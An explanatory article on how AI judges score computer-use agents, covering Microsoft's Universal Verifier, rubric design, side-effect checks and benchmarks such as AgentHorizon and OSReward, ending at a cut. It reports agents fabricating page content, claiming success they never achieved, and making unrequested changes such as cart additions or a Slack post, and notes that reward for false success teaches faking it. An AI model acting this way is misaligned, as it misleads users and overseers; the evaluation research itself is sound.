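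Moderate evidence supports the broader claim that agents are worse at visual reading than at operating controls. All five commercial agents scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher on actions than on reading, and GPT-5 in Browser Use also scored higher on actions. Comet, for example, scored 67% on actions and 58% on reading. People scored about the same on both (35% and 34%), and so did the agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Xu and colleagues ran the commercial agents in November and December 2025, so the scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 read charts.

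Model judges can misread charts too. In the Odysseys task about driving in winter, the agent has to report the snowfall shown in a forecast graphic from the National Weather Service's Mount Holly office, and the judge must read the same graphic from a screenshot. If both match a color to the same wrong amount of snow, the judge will pass a wrong answer. For tasks like this, a person could record the correct amount on the day of the test, so that the judge only has to compare two numbers.

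### A rubric for one apartment search

The following request and rubric are an invented example. A user who is starting a job in Denver wants the cheapest one-bedroom apartment on Zillow within a 15-minute walk of Union Station. "Cheapest" means the lowest advertised monthly rent, and the shorter walk breaks ties. The user wants three tabs open at the end: the cheapest apartment, the next cheapest that qualifies, and a Google Maps walking route from the cheapest apartment to the station. The agent should also report the rent, required fees and walking time for both apartments.

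| Requirement | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent limits the search to one-bedroom rentals in Denver and sorts them by rent, lowest first. | A screenshot of the results after both settings take effect | The recording shows only a click on the filter, or the results don't match it |
| 2. The agent works down the list until two apartments qualify, and checks the walk for every cheaper one it rejects. | Screenshots of the sorted list and of the route or map used to reject each apartment | The agent skips a cheaper apartment without checking it |
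| 3. Both chosen apartments are within a 15-minute walk of the station. | Google Maps screenshots showing both addresses, the walking time and that the route is on foot | The route is for driving, or starts from the wrong address |
| 4. The answer gives the correct rent, required fees and walking time for both apartments. | The final answer, compared with the screenshots | A number is wrong or missing, or the answer presents a one-time fee as monthly |
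| 5. The two listings and the route are open in separate tabs when the agent stops. | The browser's tab list, read by a program, and a screenshot of each tab | A page is missing, blank or showing something else |

The first four requirements need a judge that can read the recording. The judge also needs the final answer to check the fourth. The fifth needs a harness that inspects the browser after the agent has finished. Limiting the search to Zillow makes the second requirement checkable, since nobody could go through every apartment for rent in Denver. Ranking by advertised rent keeps the order of the list meaningful, and reporting fees separately lets the user see whether the cheapest apartment is the best deal.

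Suppose the list begins with apartments at $1,450, $1,520, $1,580 and $1,640. The agent looks up the route from the $1,450 apartment and rejects it because the walk takes 25 minutes. It overlooks the one at $1,520, chooses the next two, reports them correctly and leaves the right tabs open. It meets every requirement except the second requirement. If the $1,520 apartment is a ten-minute walk from the station, the user has missed a cheaper option and the agent deserves to fail. If the walk takes half an hour, the user still has the right apartments, and the agent fails only because it didn't check the route.

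## When a request counts as fulfilled

People who watch the same session can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the agent fulfilled the request. For example, a user might ask an agent for the cheapest room on Booking.com for two nights in May. The site won't load, so the agent finds a suitable room on Expedia and tells the user why it switched.

Microsoft's researchers wrote detailed rules for such cases and built them into a model judge called the Universal Verifier. They released it in April 2026 as the official judge for WebTailBench, a set of 609 web tasks. *Fara-7B*, the documentation for the company's small browser agent of the same name, describes the task set. The judge has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions, which cover how to write a rubric, award points and classify errors.

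### What a reasonable user would accept

The verifier judges outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A room on Expedia can pass even if the user named Booking.com, because the rules assess the result rather than the site it came from. The agent has made an error, however, if it never tried Booking.com or switched sites without saying so. This approach suits a user who named Booking.com out of habit better than one who has a Booking.com voucher, and the verifier can't distinguish between them from the request alone.

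Small inaccuracies get similar treatment. If the room costs $148.60 and the agent reports $149, most users won't mind, and the rules separate such nitpicks from critical failures. But if the user had set a limit of $149 and the room cost $149.40, the same rounding would hide that the room was over the limit. The developers also let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revise the instructions. One of its changes added a question about whether a reasonable user would call the output useful and a list of faults that never matter, such as an approximate walking time. This fixed more than ten cases where the judge had failed a good session over something minor.

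An agent can meet every stated requirement and still fail by adding something the user didn't request. If the user wants a laptop in the cart and the agent also adds a warranty, the user would have to notice the warranty to avoid paying for it.

Many requests also leave out details the agent needs. "Book me a flight," for example, gives no date or destination. Under the verifier's rules, an agent that asks for the missing details succeeds, while one that guesses fails if the result isn't what the user meant.

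The agent may also need the user's permission. Microsoft's researchers use the term "critical point" for the last moment before a payment or another action that is hard to undo. Stopping there counts as a success if the user has not given permission to continue, and as a failure if the user already has.

It isn't always clear whether the user has authorized a purchase. In one task, the user wants the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health, and tells the agent to "buy it on Amazon". The verifier's rubric requires the agent to proceed with the purchase but stop at the critical point. *Fara-1.5* similarly doesn't treat a request to book a flight as permission to pay, unless the user adds a sentence allowing the agent to submit the purchase. This protects people from purchases they didn't want, but a user who wrote "buy it" and later finds the item still in the cart may not consider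 the task done.

The rule about questions is also hard to reconcile with the outcome test. An agent that asks for a travel date counts as a success even though it has delivered nothing yet, while an agent blocked by a login page counts as a failure because the user has nothing. The difference makes sense if the conversation continues after the question, but in many benchmarks nobody answers. The training setup in *Fara-1.5* solves this with a second model that simulates the user and supplies the missing details.

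### A separate score for the work

The verifier scores process with a rubric in which each requirement is worth a number of points:

P = Σ aᵢeᵢ / Σ aᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is the maximum score for requirement i, eᵢ is the score the agent earned on it, and aᵢ is 1 if the requirement applies and 0 if it doesn't. A session is a process success if P is at least 0.8. The outcome is a separate verdict of success or failure.

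In an invented example, a user wants the cheapest refundable hotel room near Boston's South Station, the price of parking there, and a reservation through their account. The user has given permission to reserve. The site requires a password that the agent doesn't have. Two versions of the agent stop and report this, but only one had searched for the right dates.

| Requirement | Maximum | Right dates | Wrong dates |
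|---|---|---|---|
| Search the right area and dates | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Choose the cheapest refundable room in the results | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Report the daily price of parking and any conditions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reserve the room through the user's account | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Process score | | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The first agent didn't make the reservation, but it gets full points for that step because the login page was outside its control. It therefore succeeds on process but fails on outcome. Without the three points for the reservation, it would score 0.67 and fail on process too, like the agent that chose the wrong dates. A developer looking only at outcomes would see two failures, although only the second agent needs to get better at searching.

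Process can also count against an agent that reached the goal, whereas in the hotel example it showed that a failed agent had worked well. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a task completed through violations a "corrupt success". Its framework checks, among other things, whether the agent complied with policies and whether its statements matched the data it had seen. A serious violation disqualifies the attempt, even if the final state is correct.

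### Obstacles and conditions

The verifier treats login walls, websites that are down, sold-out products and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots) as outside the agent's control. It deducts points for errors within the agent's control, which include choosing the wrong product or date, overlooking an option, miscalculating and misreading a page. If the agent gets around an obstacle and delivers a correct result from another source, the outcome counts as a success. The yoga schedules that Opus 4.6 took from an internet archive probably wouldn't qualify, because they couldn't show the next classes.

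When an agent runs into an obstacle, it gets full process credit only if it reports the problem clearly and doesn't try an alternative. Taken literally, this rule gives less credit to an agent that tries a second site and fails there too, although many users would want it to try the second site.

A conditional requirement applies only if the session shows that it can be met. One task is to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, or to report that there are no direct flights. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether direct flights exist, and 4 for the seat price. In one session the flights existed and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1, or 10 of 13 points, for a score of 0.77, just short of a process success. If there had been no direct flights, the price requirement would have been left out of both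 the points earned and the points available, and an agent that correctly reported this would have scored 9 of 9. With a fixed total of 13, the same agent would have scored 0.69 and failed, even though there was no price to report.

### Requirements the user never stated

A model that writes a rubric tends to add things the user never asked for. Microsoft's researchers call these phantom criteria. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by the performers from Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. The revised rubric dropped these three items, and the agent passed with 5 of 6 points. The revised rubric still required three to five song titles per artist, a number the user hadn't given, but this didn't lower the score because the agent met the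 requirement.

A second example is less convincing. The user wanted the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta for three nights and the name and address of the nearest coffee shop. The agent scored 2 of 8 points under the old rubric and 9 of 9 under the new one, and the developers attributed the failure to two phantom criteria worth 4 points. But without those criteria, the agent would still have failed, with 2 of 4 points. It received no points for identifying the hotel under the old rubric and full points for finding the cheapest one under the new rubric, so much of the improvement came from a different judgment about the hotel.

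To keep the rubric from favoring the agent, the verifier relies mainly on writing it from the request alone, before the model has seen the session. In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the session, and the model tended to choose requirements that the agent had already met. Jang and colleagues also tell the model that writes Odysseys' hard tasks to base every rubric item on something in the request.

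Sun and colleagues instead let their judge inspect the recording or the computer before it writes the rubric. They reason that a model without this context may invent requirements about files or buttons that the program doesn't have. If a user asks an agent to save a note, the judge first finds out where the program stores its notes. Every mandatory requirement must still follow from the request, so the judge uses the folder only as a place to look for evidence. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the model following the rule after it has seen what the agent did. Writing the rubric first rules out bias from seeing the agent's actions, but it leads to more wrong guesses about the website.

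The two judges also differ when the evidence is inconclusive. The Universal Verifier always returns a verdict. Sun and colleagues' judge can mark a requirement as unknown, and when it has access to the computer, it gives no verdict on a session if a mandatory requirement remains unknown. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, it decided 78% of the sessions and matched the benchmark's own verdict on 89% of those. This works for selecting training examples, since a developer can discard the undecided sessions, but anyone publishing a success rate has to decide how to count them.

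### One mistake, one penalty

Requirements often depend on each other, so one mistake can lower the score on several. In one session, the user wanted the net worth of whichever member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys has the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducts points for choosing the wrong singer but not for the lookup, because the agent did that step correctly for the singer it had chosen. The outcome is still a failure, since the user got the wrong person's net worth.

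In Mind2Web 2 and CAP, by contrast, one failed critical item sets a whole branch to zero. The zero reflects how little use the answer is to the user, while the verifier's process score reflects how much of the work the agent did correctly. In the hotel example, the agent got all 4 points for choosing the cheapest room in its results, even though it had searched for the wrong dates and the user couldn't use that room.

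### Changes nobody asked for

A rubric written from the request can't list everything an agent might do wrong. In one task, the user wanted to compare Amazon's and AutoZone's shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent added the sensor to the cart. No requirement in the rubric mentioned the cart. To catch such cases, the verifier has a separate step that checks for lasting changes, sign-ups and additions that the user didn't request, and marks the outcome as a failure if it finds any.

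Failing an agent for any change the user didn't request is strict when the agent has only added a sensor to the cart, since some shops show exact delivery costs only there and the user can remove the item with a click. Other changes are hard to undo. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) describes a session in which the agent published changelog text that the instruction hadn't asked for. A rule that treated these cases differently would have to consider how much trouble the change causes the user.

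Side effects were rare in the sessions that Microsoft's researchers analyzed. GPT-5 caused about two per 100 sessions on WebTailBench, and the other combinations of agent and benchmark had even fewer. False claims about page content were far more common, at 40 to 108 per 100 sessions. However, tasks that mostly require looking something up give an agent few opportunities to cause side effects. The verifier also checks for them in the recording, so it can miss changes that *Fara-1.5*'s database comparison would reveal.

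### From the request to the verdict

The full procedure has nine stages:

1. A model writes the rubric from the request, and a second call checks whether any requirements depend on each other.
2. The model scores the session using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every requirement.
4. The program selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement.
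5. The model examines each selected screenshot for evidence about the requirements it was selected for.
6. The model settles which conditional requirements apply and checks the rubric's assumptions against what the session showed.
7. The model scores the requirements again with the visual evidence, which gives the process score.
8. The model looks for side effects.
9. The model gives its verdict on the outcome.

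The third stage produces a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each requirement. In the face wash session, a screenshot from the research phase scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for both steps on Amazon. The last screenshot scored 0, 6 and 10 on the same three requirements. Agents mostly work through a task in order, so high scores usually move from the first column to the last over the session.

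WebJudge gives each screenshot one score for the whole task. If each screenshot instead gets a separate score for each requirement, the program can still select one that matters for only a single small requirement. If two screenshots tie, the program selects the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. If a requirement has a screenshot rated above 7, the program can ignore earlier ones rated below 5.

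A typical session in the developers' logs had 47 screenshots and three requirements. The program could select at most five screenshots per requirement, and it selected ten different ones in total. Judging the session took 65 model calls, most of them in parallel. The limit of five could be a problem in a task like the one about knee surgeons. If a single requirement covers all ten profiles, five screenshots can't show them all, so the rubric would have to split the requirement or the evaluator would have to raise the limit. The model rates each screenshot in a separate call, so it may miss changes that are visible only when two screenshots are compared, such as a tab that has disappeared.

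The developers score each session twice, first from the text and then from the screenshots, because screenshots can lead the scoring model to give too much credit. If the agent states a price without a source and a screenshot shows a plausible price, the model may treat that page as the source. Scoring in this order exposes claims that the evidence doesn't support. In one session, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%.

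The verifier counts three kinds of unsupported claim as errors. A contradiction conflicts with a screenshot, and a fabrication has no basis in any screenshot. An omission is a claim the agent makes without looking at everything it needed to, such as naming the best team in hockey's Western Conference after checking only one of the two divisions. But an agent that has looked through a clinic's whole website without finding a booking form may report that the clinic offers no online booking. The verifier has to decide whether the missing information probably exists elsewhere, so it relies partly on its general knowledge.

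### Testing the verifier against people

To measure the verifier's accuracy, Microsoft's researchers built CUAVerifierBench, a collection of sessions with separate human labels for outcome and process. In-house annotators labeled 140 sessions, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labeled another 106. (Microsoft now offers 154 sessions in the in-house part, with one reviewer each.) Earlier judges ran on the same sessions, both with their usual models and with GPT-5.2, the main model in the Universal Verifier. These are the results for outcome, with the in-house sessions first and Browserbase's second:

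| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

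The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed session, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* defends this balance for training, because an agent rewarded for false successes learns to fake success. In evaluation, both errors matter, and a verifier that rejects many successful sessions will usually underestimate the agent's success rate.

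Microsoft's researchers attribute the Universal Verifier's lead to its design and not to the newer model, but the table shows that both matter. With the same model, the Universal Verifier has a clearly higher kappa than the older judges on both sets. Switching WebJudge to GPT-5.2 reduced its false positive rate on the in-house sessions from 22% to 7%, and running the Universal Verifier entirely on GPT-4o raised its rate to 36%. The Universal Verifier's near-zero rate depends on both its design and a strict model. Small differences in kappa are unreliable, since repeated runs with identical instructions ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

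A bigger problem is that people revised some of the labels for Browserbase's 106 sessions after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Two people first judged each session, seeing the verifier's unscored rubric but not its verdict. They then read the verdict and the reasoning behind it, and changed 34 of their judgments of outcome, 33 of them toward the verifier's. The table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it failed 62% of the sessions that people had passed.

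The revised labels may well be more accurate. One annotator had passed a session in which the agent was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result until the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the list. In another session, the agent listed services at a UPS pickup point that sounded normal but didn't appear in any screenshot. A tired reviewer could easily miss either mistake. But it isn't fair to use these labels to compare the verifier with other judges, because annotators revised them after reading the verifier's arguments.

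The revision also undermines the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.57 before they saw the verifier's verdicts and 0.53 afterwards. The verifier's kappa was close to theirs against the revised labels (0.58) but lower against the original labels (0.39).

The in-house annotators worked without seeing the verdicts, so their labels avoid this problem. However, the developers had used the same sessions to improve the verifier, which probably makes the 0.64 too favorable. All the sessions in both sets come from Fara-7B, which averages about 16 steps per task, so they provide little evidence about stronger agents on long tasks. The published rates imply that only about 20 of Browserbase's 106 sessions succeeded, so the 31% of successes wrongly marked as failures there is about six sessions.

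Even a clean test would measure agreement with Microsoft's idea of success, because the people who built the verifier also wrote the guidelines that the in-house annotators followed. Other annotators apply different standards. One of Microsoft's experts rejected eight of 30 sessions that annotators for AgentRewardBench had passed. The companies involved also have an interest in the result. Microsoft scores its own agents with the verifier, and Browserbase sells an evaluation service based on it. Browserbase advertises a false-positive rate of "essentially 0%", but the rate was 8% on the sessions it contributed.

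### Rescoring published results

Microsoft's researchers applied the verifier to sessions by GPT-5 and Fara-7B on three benchmarks and compared the success rates with those from each benchmark's original judge:

| | Original judge | Universal Verifier, outcome | Universal Verifier, process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on WebVoyager | 90.6% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| Fara-7B on WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
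| GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 48.6% | 64.9% |
| Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 on WebTailBench | 62.5% | 39.9% | 63.5% |
| Fara-7B on WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 39.6% |

On WebVoyager, GPT-5's lead over Fara-7B grows from 16 to 33 percentage points under the stricter judge, because the original judge had counted many of Fara-7B's failures as successes.

The new figures aren't the true success rates either, because the verifier makes errors too. If f is the share of failures it wrongly passes and m is the share of successes it wrongly fails, then:

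true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

Fara-7B's true success rate on WebVoyager would be (0.379 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.32), or about 55%, using the error rates from the in-house sessions, and about 49% using those from Browserbase's sessions. Both estimates are well above the verifier's 37.9% and well below the original 74.6%, but they depend on the verifier's error rates being the same on these tasks as on the labeled ones.

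The verifier rejected 32% of Fara-7B's good sessions, but it must reject a smaller share of GPT-5's. At a 32% rejection rate, it could pass at most 68% of GPT-5's sessions, even if the agent never made a mistake, yet it passed 71%. Without human labels for GPT-5, the size of the difference is unknown, so GPT-5's true success rate on WebVoyager remains uncertain.

The process scores are up to 24 points higher than the outcome scores. Obstacles explain only part of this gap, because a session can lose a fifth of its points to ordinary mistakes and still count as a process success. Readers therefore need to know which score a published figure refers to. Microsoft reports an outcome score of 38.4% for Fara-7B on WebTailBench, but the rescored outcome is 23.2%, so the 38.4% probably came from an earlier judge.

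### When a website blocks the agent

Under Odysseys' strict rule, a blocked agent fails the requirement, and the Universal Verifier's outcome verdict is usually the same. The two differ on whether a second score should give credit for good work before the block. Dong and colleagues classify such a session as a broken task before they look for any mistakes by the agent.

The choice of scoring rule can noticeably change a success rate. Suppose an agent completes 45 of 100 tasks, works faultlessly on another 10 until a login wall or an outage stops it, and does badly on the other 45. The strict rule and the verifier's outcome score both give 45%. Leaving out the blocked tasks gives 50%. The process score gives 55%, assuming that all 45 completed tasks also pass on process.

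The simplest argument for the strict rule is that a user who wanted a reservation doesn't have one. Blocks also depend partly on the agent and its harness. Microsoft notes that a meaningful share of the airline, shop and ticket websites in WebTailBench block an ordinary automated browser, and recommends running the tests through Browserbase's service to reduce this. A product is worse if websites often block it, and a score that ignores blocks would not show this. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA on the first page and reports it clearly could even get a full process score without doing the difficult part of the task.

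Process is also harder to judge than outcome. People can check whether a reservation exists more easily than they can agree on whether an agent should have tried another hotel. Browserbase's annotators had a kappa of 0.45 when they first judged process success, compared with 0.57 for outcome. Their kappa for process fell to 0.40 after they saw the verifier's reasoning.

On the other hand, scores under the strict rule depend on both the agent's ability and the state of the web on the day of the test. If two agents attempt the same task a week apart and the site is down for one of them, that agent scores zero for a reason unrelated to its ability. A developer also can't tell from the zero what to fix.

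The case for scoring process is strongest in training. An agent that reports a login wall and an agent that invents a confirmation number both leave the user without a reservation, but a developer wants to encourage only the first. *Fara-1.5* accepts sessions on live websites as training examples if their process score is at least 0.8 and they pass checks for efficiency and for correct behavior at critical points. This lets the model learn from sessions in which an agent handled an obstacle well. It also lets in some bad examples, since the verifier wrongly passed 4% of the process failures in the in-house sessions and 20% in Browserbase's.

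## Whether model judges can read long recordings

The error rates of Microsoft's verifier were measured on CUAVerifierBench, whose sessions average about 16 steps. A long browsing session can run to a hundred steps, and the evidence that shows whether the agent succeeded may be in a single screenshot near the middle. Several groups have therefore tested judges on sets of longer or more varied recordings that people had already labeled.

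### The first results

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web sessions by four models, and six experts marked whether each one had succeeded. None of the 12 model judges tested reached a precision of 70%, so more than three in ten of the sessions each judge marked as successful had failed. Xue and colleagues' WebJudge later exceeded 70% on the same collection.

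Some of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's claims. In one session, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent left the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

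Such errors can also change which agent looks better. On WebArena tasks, the experts passed 42% of the sessions by a GPT-4o agent and 33% of those by a Qwen2.5-VL agent. A GPT-4o judge passed 50% of the GPT-4o agent's sessions and 53% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's, which put the weaker agent slightly ahead.

These judges ran on models that are now old, so the 70% ceiling says little about the judges of late 2026.

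### Swapped recordings

A failed agent often leaves obvious signs, such as an empty document. AgentHorizon, which Lù and colleagues released in October 2026, removes most of these signs. Professional annotators wrote pairs of requests that differ in an important requirement, then carried out both while software recorded the screenshots and actions. Each recording is a candidate success for its own request and counts as a failure for the other, even though it shows a person competently finishing a very similar job.

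One request calls for a logo with a triangular accent. In the swapped recording, which takes 115 steps in the drawing programs Inkscape and GIMP, the person draws a pentagon instead, then recolors it and exports the design as requested. The logo looks fine, so a judge will notice the problem only if it compares the shape with the request.

The failures are close to certain, since reviewers spent about 15 minutes on each of the 850 swapped recordings and found none that satisfied the other request. The successes were harder to establish, because reviewers had unresolved doubts about 327 of the 850 candidates and excluded them, even though a professional had made each recording to fulfill the request. That left 523 successes and 850 failures, or 1,373 items in all. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358.

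Lù and colleagues checked that a judge couldn't tell successes from failures using the recordings alone. Without the request, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B marked about 99% of both the successes and the failures as successful. A judge given the request and only the final screenshot scored no better than chance, and one given the request and the list of actions but no screenshots scored 58%. For near misses like these, a judge needs to see screenshots from during the session as well as from the end.

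### Balanced accuracy

Like raw agreement, plain accuracy can flatter a judge when one outcome is more common. The harder part of AgentHorizon has 227 successes and 301 failures, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 57% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) / 2

The judge that rejects everything now scores (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%, and so does one that accepts everything or flips a coin.

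To find the harder items, three open-weight models judged each recording eight times. An item went into the hard split if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct, and otherwise into an easier split of 683. (Another 162 items are reserved for developing judges.) Lù and colleagues then tested judges in two ways. Some had tools, so they could search the list of actions and open the screenshots they chose. Others received every screenshot and action in one request. These are some of the results on the hard split:

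| Judge | Method | Balanced accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 77.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.0% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |
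| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Tools | 52.1% | 58.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | All at once | 53.6% | 64.8% | 42.5% |

With this many items, each balanced accuracy is uncertain by three or four points either way, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7, and both changes are too large to be chance. Both also appear on the easier split, though Qwen's is smaller there.

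It isn't clear why, because the two methods differ in more than the freedom to search. To fit a whole recording into one request, the researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, which makes small text hard to read. For Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they also merged the screenshots in groups of four. With tools, a judge's score depends heavily on the harness, the program that runs it. Qwen scored about 70% in two harnesses and 51% in a third, OpenHands, with the same prompt.

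Some models can't take a long recording in one request. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges mark an agent's progress step by step over hundreds of steps. It reports that several models returned errors because the request was too large or contained too many images or too much text.

GPT-5.5 with tools opened an average of about 12 screenshots per recording, roughly a tenth of them, and used the list of actions to select them. Each verdict cost about 40 cents.

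### Rejecting good work and accepting bad

Two judges with similar balanced accuracy can give very different success rates. Suppose an agent really succeeds on half of its tasks. At the error rates in the table, GPT-5.5 with tools would give a success rate of (0.5 × 71.8%) + (0.5 × 10.0%), or about 41%. Qwen without tools would give (0.5 × 93.8%) + (0.5 × 38.5%), or about 66%. An ordinary benchmark would have more clear-cut sessions, so the gap would probably be smaller.

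Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly passed and wrongly failed sessions at about the same rate. In one recording, the person completed a project-management workflow in Trello and then posted the update to a Slack channel for all staff, which the request hadn't called for. Opus passed the session because the requested work was there, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Opus also failed a correct session because it judged that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder.

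Judges had particular trouble identifying unwanted side effects like the Slack post. GPT-5.5 rejected the session and gave the side effect as the reason in only 24% of such cases, and every other judge did worse. These figures don't measure how many side effects the judges missed, because a judge that rejected the session but chose another category also counts as wrong.

AgentHorizon's results apply only partly to browsing. Its recordings show people, mostly working in two desktop programs, and the failures are all near misses. Real agents also get stuck in loops or run out of steps, and those failures are probably easier to recognize. But the people in these recordings didn't write a confident summary at the end, so the benchmark can't show how easily a false one would mislead a judge. The benchmark also doesn't estimate how often independent reviewers would agree on the labels.

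### One small model with two very different results

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scores near chance on AgentHorizon's hard split, with or without tools. However, Odysseys uses a preview version of the same model as its judge, and that judge agreed with people on about 92% of individual requirements.

The rates Jang and colleagues published imply a balanced accuracy of about 92% for Odysseys' verdicts on whole tasks, compared with 54% at best on AgentHorizon's hard split and 75% on its easier split.

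Asking about one requirement at a time may explain some of the difference. It is easier to judge whether a recipe page shows the cooking time than whether a hundred steps fulfilled a 270-word request. The Odysseys study also ran a judge that gave one verdict per session, apparently with the same small model. Its balanced accuracy works out to about 76%, almost the same as Flash Lite's on AgentHorizon's easier split. But the way people marked those sessions may have favored the rubric judge, so the gap between 76% and 92% could overstate the benefit of asking about requirements separately.

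The tasks also differ: Odysseys mostly involves text on web pages and asks for visible proof, while AgentHorizon includes shapes in a drawing and settings in unfamiliar programs. The difference in failures may matter even more. Some Odysseys failures are obvious, such as when the agent never creates the requested document, but every AgentHorizon failure is a finished piece of work. The hard split also contains only items on which other models had already made mistakes.

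No published experiment separates these explanations. A direct test would be to write a rubric for each AgentHorizon request and have Flash Lite judge the same recordings one requirement at a time. The question "Is the accent a triangle?" would probably help Flash Lite judge the logo, but the rubric would not help with the Slack post unless it also included a general check for side effects.

### How much judges rely on the agent's own account

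Unlike AgentHorizon, the *OSReward* benchmark (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) uses sessions by agents. It tested 27 judges on 1,019 sessions on phones, desktops and the web, with most of the web tasks on live sites. Three people labeled each session, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Sessions run up to 100 steps. Each judge received the agent's reasoning and actions for every step but only the last five screenshots, so the benchmark tests reading a long text record more than searching through images.

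Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an accuracy of 89.7%. On 284 hard sessions, many of which had divided the annotators, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. A judge that always answered "failure" would have had the same accuracy, because 70% of the hard sessions had failed. But that judge's balanced accuracy would have been 50%, compared with about 70% for Opus 4.8.

Across all the judges, wrongly passing a failed session was three times as common as wrongly failing a successful one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the agent's text. When they removed the text, the judges' accuracy fell by 7 points on average, and by several times that on web tasks. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen made little difference.

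This experiment does not fully support the conclusion that judges simply believe what agents claim, because the removed text also included evidence, in the form of a record of what the agent clicked and typed. When the researchers removed only the agent's reasoning and kept its actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. The judges' errors support the researchers' explanation better, since many of the hard sessions end with the agent reporting success it never achieved.

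The small effect of screenshots also seems to conflict with AgentHorizon, where judges without screenshots did badly. Differences in the kinds of failure may explain this. In OSReward, 86% of the failures involved a mistake in planning or reasoning, which a judge can often find in the text. The judges had more trouble with failures that depended on reading the screen, and AgentHorizon's pentagon failure is of that kind.

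Running a judge several times does not easily fix its errors. With some randomness allowed in its output, the same judge changed its verdict on 6% to 9% of sessions when run on them again. But a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to misjudge the same sessions.

### Judges that use the computer themselves

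Some failures aren't visible in the recording. In one desktop task, the user wants to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opens the right panel and clicks at the switch, but the panel disappears, and the next screenshot shows only the desktop. The agent reports success, but even a judge with every screenshot can't tell whether the switch moved.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, solve this by letting the judge use the computer after the agent has stopped. Their judge, VAGEN, dates from February 2026 and begins with the cheapest evidence:

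1. It reads the request, a summary of the agent's actions and the last screenshot. If these settle the matter, it stops.
2. If they don't, it opens earlier screenshots from the steps that seem relevant.
3. If it is still unsure, it runs commands or operates the computer with mouse and keyboard.

The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions so that mistaken reasoning is less likely to mislead the judge. In the Do Not Disturb task, VAGEN first looked at the old screenshots, then opened the panel and found the switch off.

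On 361 OSWorld tasks attempted by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with the human labels on 93% of sessions. A judge with the full list of actions and the last 15 screenshots agreed on 85%. Most of VAGEN's advantage seems to come from using the computer. When Cui and colleagues removed its computer-use tools, its agreement with the benchmark's coded checks fell from 83% to 79%, about the same as the judge that only read the recording.

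They argue that the method works because checking a task is easier than doing it, and point out that the same model completed 56% of the tasks but judged 83% of them correctly. This comparison overstates the judge's advantage, because a judge that always answered "success" would already have been right about 56% of the time, while an agent completes no tasks by default.

### VeriCUA

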